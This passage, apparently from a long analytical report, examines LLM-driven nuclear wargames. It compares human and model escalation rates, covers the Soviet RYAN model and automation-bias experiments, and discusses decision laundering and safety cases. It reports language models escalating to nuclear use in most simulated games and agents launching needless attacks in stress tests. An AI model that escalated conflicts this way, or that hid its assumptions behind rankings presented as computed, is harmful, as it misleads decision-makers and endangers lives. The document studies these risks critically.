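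Players in a different kind of game were much less restrained. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) analysed 425 online games of SIGNAL, in which three invented countries, two of them with nuclear weapons, compete for infrastructure, resources and territory over five rounds. The players included people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The published statistics imply that somebody used a nuclear weapon in about 73 per cent of the games. Excluding the final round, after which players know nobody can retaliate, the figure is still between 61 and 66 per cent.

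Payne's models reached the tactical nuclear threshold in 95 per cent of games, but these results make that seem less peculiar to machines. People also used nuclear weapons in most games when they were competing for points in an abstract world and had nothing real to lose. Comparing Payne's models with Pauly's officials would therefore exaggerate the difference between machines and people, because the two groups played very different games.

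The type of person playing may also matter. Pauly found that senior officials were much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. Reddie and Goldblum found that nuclear use in SIGNAL games differed only negligibly with the number of players who had a degree, knowledge of nuclear issues or a national security job. These findings may be compatible, since few people who work in national security have had to advise a president.

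Reddie and Goldblum also surveyed people about similar crises. Adding low-yield nuclear weapons to an arsenal made escalation more likely in the survey, but in the game the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Jensen and colleagues' benchmark and Touchent's test resemble surveys more than games, so their results may not predict how a model would play a long crisis. GPT-5.2, for example, seems to have played a long crisis quite differently from the way it answered a single question about nuclear weapons.

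Some evidence suggests that replacing people with computer models changes the results. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021), a history of early wargaming at RAND, found that computer models made play more "rational" but also led to more nuclear use, according to Lamparth and colleagues. Those models had little in common with an LLM, but the finding suggests that human players show restraint for reasons that designers find hard to write down, even if the players seldom describe those reasons as ethics.

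### No war to check against

Reddie and Goldblum write that they would ideally have checked their game against the historical record, but no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war. Studies like Lamparth and colleagues' can establish whether a model plays a wargame as experts do, but not whether the model or the experts would behave like a government in a nuclear crisis.

Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable?*, asks why planners' scenarios feature nuclear use when no state has used nuclear weapons since 1945, and points to the political difficulty of crossing the threshold, which scenarios tend to leave out. If scenarios do leave this out, human and AI players could agree with each other and still both use nuclear weapons more readily than real leaders would.

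The best evidence that human games are realistic is an anecdote, and nobody can offer even that much for an LLM. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, had taken part in games that Schelling designed a few months before the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis he remarked that it "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". He was presumably judging the arguments and the atmosphere, since nobody yet knew how the crisis would end.

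### Is it a mistake to optimise at all?

Panda and Reddie would object even to a more accurate model, because they define a wargame as a way of studying human judgement under uncertainty and pressure. Analysts learn from what the players decide, but also from which intelligence they ignored, whether working in a team made them more aggressive, and how they explained themselves afterwards. Panda and Reddie call it a category error to treat a wargame as a search for the best reply, because the search discards the reasoning that the game was meant to produce. Games between LLMs provide data about LLMs, and since nobody can fully explain why a model made a particular choice, Panda and Reddie see such games as an opaque version of the computer models that analysts already had.

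They object to removing the human players, not to running many games or using statistics. Reddie helped to run SIGNAL, which did both. They would rather use LLMs to write scenarios, suggest enemy replies to human players and sort through debriefing notes.

Panda and Reddie's argument works well against anyone who presents a thousand LLM games as evidence of what American or Russian leaders would do, but it is weaker against a planner who makes no such claim. That planner could avoid the category error by using NATO's term, "simulation-assisted analysis", but to find the best threat, the planner would still need an adversary model that reacts as real leaders would. Panda and Reddie also assume that people will make the decisions in a nuclear war. If leaders come to rely on LLMs for advice, data about how LLMs behave will be partly evidence of how a crisis would unfold.

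Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that LLMs will ever play as an expert does in a matrix game, where players propose actions in their own words and argue about whether those actions would work. Cohen points out that people forget things, hold grudges and understand that the real aim is to survive, whereas an LLM draws on far more information than any official and tries to produce the best output. She also doubts that an LLM would keep a confidential discussion secret.

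Designers could close some of these gaps more easily than others. They can limit what a model remembers, as Payne did by showing his players only the last five turns, though they would have to guess what a tired official would forget. Grudges are harder to add if a model plays a pacifist and a sociopath in the same way. Still, the word "ever" goes beyond the evidence, because that result comes from models that are several generations old. Cohen's point about survival is the most persuasive, since a penalty for national destruction is only another number in a model's score. But human players don't die when they lose a wargame either, and some of them used nuclear weapons freely in SIGNAL.

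Payne responds to such doubts by arguing that AI simulation can be a powerful tool for strategic analysis if researchers first calibrate it against known patterns of human reasoning. One pattern they could check comes from the 2024 study, in which expert teams that chose a de-escalatory action in the first move chose an aggressive one in the second 67 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4 and 85 per cent for GPT-3.5. A researcher could adjust a model until it reproduced several such patterns and then test it on a game not used in the adjustment.

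This would be an improvement, but someone would have to choose which people the model should imitate. A model calibrated on Pauly's officials would almost never use nuclear weapons, while one calibrated on SIGNAL's players would use them in most games. The officials seem the better choice for modelling a government, but they were Americans of the 1950s, 1960s and early 1970s, and planners usually need to understand an adversary from outside that group. A model's training data may also include accounts of the famous games and crises, in which case it could reproduce them without reasoning as the players did.

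League and Dawson's proposed controlled experiments avoid this difficulty because they need no human standard. They would change one feature of a game at a time to test only whether a goal, a menu or a phrase caused a particular model to escalate. A planner would learn how the tool behaves and when to distrust it, but not how closely it resembles the adversary.

### One model's first choice

Suppose a planner describes a crisis to a model, which ranks a nuclear threat first and a blockade second. The easiest check is to repeat the question. If the model ranks the threat first in 60 per cent of runs and the blockade first in the rest, a single run has a 40 per cent chance of misidentifying its more frequent choice. A majority vote over five runs lowers that chance to 32 per cent, and one over 101 runs lowers it to about 2 per cent. Repetition also reduces the part of the optimizer's curse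 that comes from chance variation between runs. But it only shows which option the model usually ranks first under one wording of the question.

The planner can then change details that should make no difference, such as the phrasing, the order of the options, the language, or a remark that this is a test. If translating the prompt into Japanese moves the blockade to first place, neither ranking is a sound basis for a threat. If the planner changes the adversary's name, the ranking perhaps should change, but the planner would need a reason for the change that a specialist on that country would accept.

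Consulting a second model is also worthwhile. In the benchmark, a planner using ERNIE would have seen nuclear options about a third as often as one using GLM. A difference that large is a good reason not to rely on either model's first choice. Agreement between models is less reassuring than it looks, because they learn from many of the same texts.

If the same option ranked first across prompts and models, the result would not depend on any single prompt or model. The ranking could still rest on wrong assumptions about the adversary, and it would compare only the options on the planner's list. So the planner should also let the model reject the whole list, as Jensen and colleagues did. Many of the alternatives they received were conditional offers, in which one side does something if the other does something in return. The agreement that ended the Cuban missile crisis was of this kind, and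 a list of threats and attacks would not have included it.

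## What happens when a computed answer reaches decision-makers

In the early 1980s the KGB reportedly sent the Soviet Politburo monthly reports from a computer model called RYAN, after the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The model expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. A low figure was meant as a warning that the United States might be tempted to strike first. RYAN gave this figure to the people who would have had to choose a strategy, but it did not rank strategies for them.

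### The RYAN index

*The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990), a secret review that the US government later declassified in part, describes the model in unusual detail. The KGB developed it in the mid-1970s and put it into service in 1979, after telling the Politburo that it could no longer assess the balance between the superpowers without such a model. The model held 40,000 weighted items of data. About 200 staff entered new figures, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret data on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The specialists who built the model reportedly chose the military, political and economic factors they thought had decided the Second World War.

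The model set American power at 100. Its experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and would have preferred 70. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security. One partly censored sentence also mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40, though the missing words may attribute this to a single source. The Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made any plans based on the scores, and the model apparently had no link to military operational plans.

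A reading of 45 is less precise than it looks. If the model overstated Soviet power by an eighth, the true figure was already 40, and with 40,000 weights, nobody could have ruled out an error of that size.

KGB analysts interpreted the index on the premise that the United States might attack once it had decisive superiority. The bigger problem was that RYAN could not test this premise, because it measured only relative strength. The premise fits poorly with at least one case, October 1962, when the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union and a serious provocation, yet Kennedy chose a blockade.

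### Did Soviet leaders believe it?

RYAN was also the name of an intelligence operation. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of his officers that the new American administration was preparing for war. He ordered a worldwide search for signs of a nuclear first strike. Many of the KGB's own specialists on the United States reportedly had serious doubts about his views, and some officers abroad thought the instructions were badly designed because of rushed deadlines.

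In *A Cold War Conundrum*, a study of the operation, Fischer concluded that the fear was real. The Board reached the same conclusion, citing secret speeches and directives and changes in Soviet military readiness. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that practised the release of nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, the wider manoeuvres included a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers, and participants sometimes called bomber flights nuclear "strikes".

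American intelligence agencies had judged in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict and that their warnings were propaganda. The historian Simon Miles also rejects the story of a near-war in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). He argues from Warsaw Pact archives that RYAN was nowhere near operational at the time of Able Archer and that Soviet-bloc observers watched the exercise calmly. This is hard to reconcile with the Board's account of a model in service since 1979, though part of the disagreement may be over whether "RYAN" means the computer or the search for evidence. In 1984 President Reagan asked his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or were just "huffing and puffing", and the National Security Archive thinks the answer was "both".

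Even if the fear was real, the computer may not have caused it. Soviet leaders had other reasons to worry, including new American missiles in Europe that they calculated could reach Moscow in about eight minutes. The Board thought a model that seemed scientific might have appealed to a Politburo made up mostly of trained engineers, but admitted that the model's influence on their thinking was "not clear". It is safest to conclude that RYAN expressed an existing fear as a number. This could still have mattered, because a falling index would have made the fear harder to dispute.

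The Board mainly criticized the American analysts, who had given the president one confident answer without using a computer. It thought they should have described three possibilities: that the Soviet warnings were propaganda, that they came from a power struggle in the Kremlin, or that they expressed a real fear. For each, the president needed a rough probability and an estimate of the danger of wrongly dismissing it.

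An example shows why both numbers matter. Suppose there was only a 20 per cent chance that the fear was real, and that ignoring a real fear would do 100 points of harm while taking precautions against an imaginary one would do 5. The expected harm is then 20 points from ignoring the warnings and 4 from taking precautions, so the president should allow for an explanation that is probably wrong. A list ranked by likelihood alone would have put that explanation near the bottom.

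### Who trusts the machine

Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion is rejecting its advice even when it is reliable. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Participants identified aircraft as their own side's or the enemy's by the wings, wingtips and tail. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. They gave an answer, usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little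 more were the most likely to over-trust it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample aged 25 or under who had been to university. In easier rounds where the AI was wrong, an estimated 18 per cent of the public's answers switched to the AI's mistake, compared with 8 per cent of the cadets'. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between the two. Neither group cared much whether the adviser was a person or a machine.

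The comparison has some weaknesses. The public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. They also got only 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, hardly better than chance, while the cadets got 77 per cent. People who cannot tell the aircraft apart have a decent reason to take advice from any source. The gap remained when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill.

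Both groups also appeared to trust the AI too little. Kahn and colleagues report that the groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. I would not put much weight on the 45 per cent figure.

The paper describes the analysis as covering advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. But the analysis includes 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets, about as many as the design would produce if every easier round with AI advice were included. If so, many of the people counted as rejecting correct advice had kept a first answer that was already right.

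Too little trust in a computer system can also be deadly. In 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, and the crew overrode it.

### From an aircraft to a nuclear crisis

These experiments show that training may help people use machine advice, but identifying aircraft is very different from handling a nuclear crisis. An aircraft has a correct label, and in the easier rounds participants could see enough to check it. The cadets did well partly because they considered how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. Nobody could truthfully tell a president that a ranking of nuclear threats had been extensively tested in a nuclear crisis.

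Leaders in a crisis would usually have advisers who disagree with each other and more than ten seconds to decide, which should make them harder to mislead. But a recommendation may pass through several offices before it reaches them, and they may not know which parts came from a machine.

The experiments also measured only errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice. They could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system did not prompt them. This gap is serious for nuclear planning because a leader who receives a list of four options may never ask about a fifth.

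A system's good record can make over-trust worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If a planning tool had been right about fuel and flight times for months, its users could therefore trust its ranking of threats more than they should.

Commanders in conventional wars already work with such systems. Kahn and colleagues describe an American unit in which 20 people using the Maven Smart System, a targeting tool, matched the performance of a cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. The smaller staff, however, cannot question as many recommendations as the larger one could.

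### Threats without a veto

A government might also want less human control because a human can back down. Schwartz and Horowitz tested their argument that automation can make threats credible in survey experiments with British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public, using a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia. They found that automating nuclear threats could increase both the threats' credibility and respondents' willingness to back down.

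In the earlier credibility game, the challenger expects the defender to concede. A machine that fires without the defender's approval is attractive because it removes that expectation, but it also removes the last person who could notice that the attack was not real.

Suppose an automated system has a 1 per cent chance each year of mistaking something else for an attack, and officers with a veto would catch nine out of ten of these mistakes. Over 30 years, the chance of an accidental launch is about 3 per cent with the veto and 26 per cent without it.

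Automation may not settle whether a threat is credible. A leader who has announced an automatic system has a strong reason to keep a secret off switch. The adversary knows this, so he has to guess whether the leader could stop the machine instead of whether the leader would fire. Survey respondents can take the scenario's description of the system as true, which a real adversary could not do.

A wargame's recommendation could bind a leader in a weaker way. A president who has publicly promised to follow the best available simulation would suffer politically for ignoring it. Such a promise might make a threat seem more credible, but it would also make a bad recommendation harder to reject.

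### Decision laundering

Matlin (2026) argues in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that no wargame using language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, backed by evidence that outsiders can check. Matlin names five ways such wargames can fail: decision laundering, adjudication opacity, role collapse, escalation through adjudication, and failure of strategic imagination.

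Decision laundering is probably the most important of these for a leader. The term suggests that, as in money laundering, a respectable process hides where something came from. In a wargame, the process hides a choice that somebody made.

The earlier comparison of patience with an ultimatum shows how this could happen without anyone lying. With no penalty for time, the ultimatum scored higher when expected deaths had a weight of 2.4, and patience scored higher when the weight was 2.6. Suppose a contractor chooses 2.4 because an older project used it. An analyst runs 10,000 crises and finds that the ultimatum ranks first. A colonel writes that it outperformed the alternatives, and an adviser tells the president that the modelling supports it. Nobody believes they have decided how many deaths a diplomatic success is worth, because the contractor thought he was filling in a default and the president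 thinks she is hearing a finding.

People can also misuse a simulation deliberately. An official who already favours the ultimatum can try ten defensible settings and report only the one whose result supports it. A leader can decide first and cite the simulation afterwards.

This can happen without AI. If Kaufmann was right that assured destruction was a device for fending off the Air Force, then Congress received McNamara's judgement about when to stop buying missiles as a calculated requirement. Similarly, in RYAN, KGB analysts started from the belief that American superiority meant a danger of attack, and the Politburo received that belief back each month as a measurement.

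LLMs make it easier to pass off judgments as computed results because they can write a fluent justification for whatever they rank first. The choices behind the ranking are also hard to find because they are spread across prompts, training data and thousands of rulings. Shrivastava and colleagues cite Brewer and Blair, who warned in 1979 that computer simulations of crisis decisions might mislead policymakers by failing to capture the complexity of real crises.

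Analysts could partly remedy this by stating the hidden choice alongside the result. An analyst who found that the ultimatum came first could report that it does so only for a leader who would accept more than 4 million expected deaths to turn certain failure into certain success. The finding is the same, but this wording lets the president see what she is being asked to approve.

### The other four failures

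Adjudication opacity means that nobody can tell why the judge ruled as it did. A planner might read that a blockade failed without knowing whether the judge ruled that way because there were too few ships or because one phrase in the order sounded hesitant. Matlin points out that in a game played in ordinary language, the model's words determine both what a player attempts and what then becomes true in the simulation.

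Role collapse occurs when players who are supposed to differ start to act alike. For example, the pacifists and sociopaths that GPT-4 simulated made much the same choices.

An adjudicator can cause escalation that no player chose. Suppose a player fires a warning shot and the adjudicator rules that it sinks a destroyer. The other side retaliates, and the final count includes the warning shot among the strategies that lead to war. Payne's accident rule also caused escalation that no player chose, but he published the odds. An LLM adjudicator could cause such escalation without anyone having written a rule for it.

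A failure of strategic imagination leaves good options out of the game. The players may never propose trading missiles in Turkey for missiles in Cuba, or the judge may reject the trade as unrealistic because it does not fit the usual pattern.

Matlin does not think ordinary benchmarks can establish that AI agents that might influence decisions are safe. For now, he would stress-test them in open-ended wargames. These games can expose faults, such as an agent launching a needless attack, but one game in which an agent behaves well does not show that it is safe.

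One objection to Matlin's rule is that human wargames and staff estimates have informed nuclear policy for decades without safety cases, and most could not supply one. The rule also seems too strict if "inform" covers sorting debriefing notes or suggesting questions for a human game, because people can check that work. It is much more reasonable for a ranking of nuclear threats. The safety case for a ranking would mainly have to show that the top-ranked threat deters the real adversary, and there is no obvious way to collect evidence for that.

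### The case for using them anyway

The best argument for these tools is that leaders already consider too few possibilities. Researcher Leo Keay's RUSI article *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes hundreds of simulations of crises, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear first use tended to occur when one side was about to lose the conventional campaign, before its survival was at stake. Nuclear use usually stayed limited, and stalemates and bargaining were more common than decisive victories.

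Keay reached similar conclusions from human tabletop exercises and treats the agreement as corroboration. It is slightly weaker evidence than he suggests, because he gave the model doctrine, historical cases and insights from wargames. Some of the agreement may come from the model repeating what he had already learned from those games.

His wider argument, which does not depend on those results, is that simulations should map possible paths through a crisis instead of predicting one. SAGE's developers similarly say they are not looking for a single answer. He argues that refusing to use simulations would mean relying on narrower evidence where mistakes are catastrophic. Simulations could also help offset the habit of writing opening scenarios that lead to war, which CSIS criticises. Software that drafted 40 different openings in an afternoon could help staff notice that they had been rehearsing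 only one kind of war.

Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, expect the opposite effect, arguing that AI systems filter the information and options that reach commanders, who then work with the software's priorities instead of the unfiltered situation. Rautenbach, in *Play to prevent*, also expects that people will mostly keep the final say on nuclear use, but thinks it is vital to find out where AI might influence them.

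The same program could plausibly widen the choice at one stage and narrow it at another. For example, it could suggest 40 moves to a staff that had thought of six, then rank all 46 and put only the top three on a slide. Staffs could reduce the danger of narrowing by writing down their own options before seeing the program's, and by sending the commander some that ranked low. An experiment could test the overall effect by giving the program to half of a group of staffs and comparing how many different options reached the commander in each half.

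### What the pledges cover

Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having promised, in some form, to keep people in charge of any nuclear launch: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel and North Korea.

The latest US-Chinese statements are less firm than they sound. After talks between Presidents Trump and Xi, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) quotes China's account, which said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a stronger condition than human involvement.

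These pledges are still worth having, because they rule out the automatic launch system that Schwartz and Horowitz warn about. But they concern the decision to use a weapon, and most of a deterrence strategy happens before that. A state could let software estimate the chance of an attack, draft and rank the options, and recommend an alert or a public threat. If a president then ordered a nuclear strike after reading only the top line, a human would have made the decision, and the state would have kept its pledge.

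The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, is broader but does cover advice. Under it, states should train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits, so that they are less prone to automation bias. The West Point results suggest that such training could help somewhat. But the designer's choice of weights can still determine which option ranks first, and even a well-trained president cannot question an assumption that nobody has shown her.

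### From a ranking to a decision

A program can rank options, but someone with the authority to commit the country has to adopt one before it becomes policy. In 1962, a program might have ranked trading American missiles in Turkey for Soviet missiles in Cuba first. Kennedy would still have had to commit the United States to the trade, and Khrushchev would have had to believe that he would keep his word.

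That person also has to answer for the result. Annett and Giordano want military doctrine to keep commanders responsible for AI-influenced decisions, and Keay agrees that accountability cannot be automated. Accountability matters before the decision too, because an official who expects to defend a choice to a legislature or a court has a strong reason to ask what the adversary model assumed. If responsibility is divided among a contractor, an analyst and a piece of software, perhaps nobody will ask about those assumptions.

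Some of the questions are legal and moral, and a designer cannot settle them all in advance. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to the law of war, but it could not decide whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. A program can apply a ban on certain targets, but someone has to judge whether the present crisis is such an extreme case. Someone also has to choose the weights, which set how much risk to other people's lives a political aim is worth, and a leader who accepts the default weights leaves that choice to the designer.

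A human signature does not guarantee that any of this has happened. If a president has six minutes to choose among three options and doesn't know how the software ranked them, the ranking largely determines her choice. It would be a good sign if she could name an assumption that would have changed her choice had it been false.

Deterrence adds a further difficulty because a leader has to decide whether to make a threat and, if it fails, whether to carry it out. The simulated government may carry out its threat every time because a designer wrote a rule requiring it. A real leader would have to decide again after the adversary had attacked, when retaliation could no longer prevent the attack and might bring a much worse one. If she would hesitate at that point, the simulation's high score is for a strategy that her government has not adopted.
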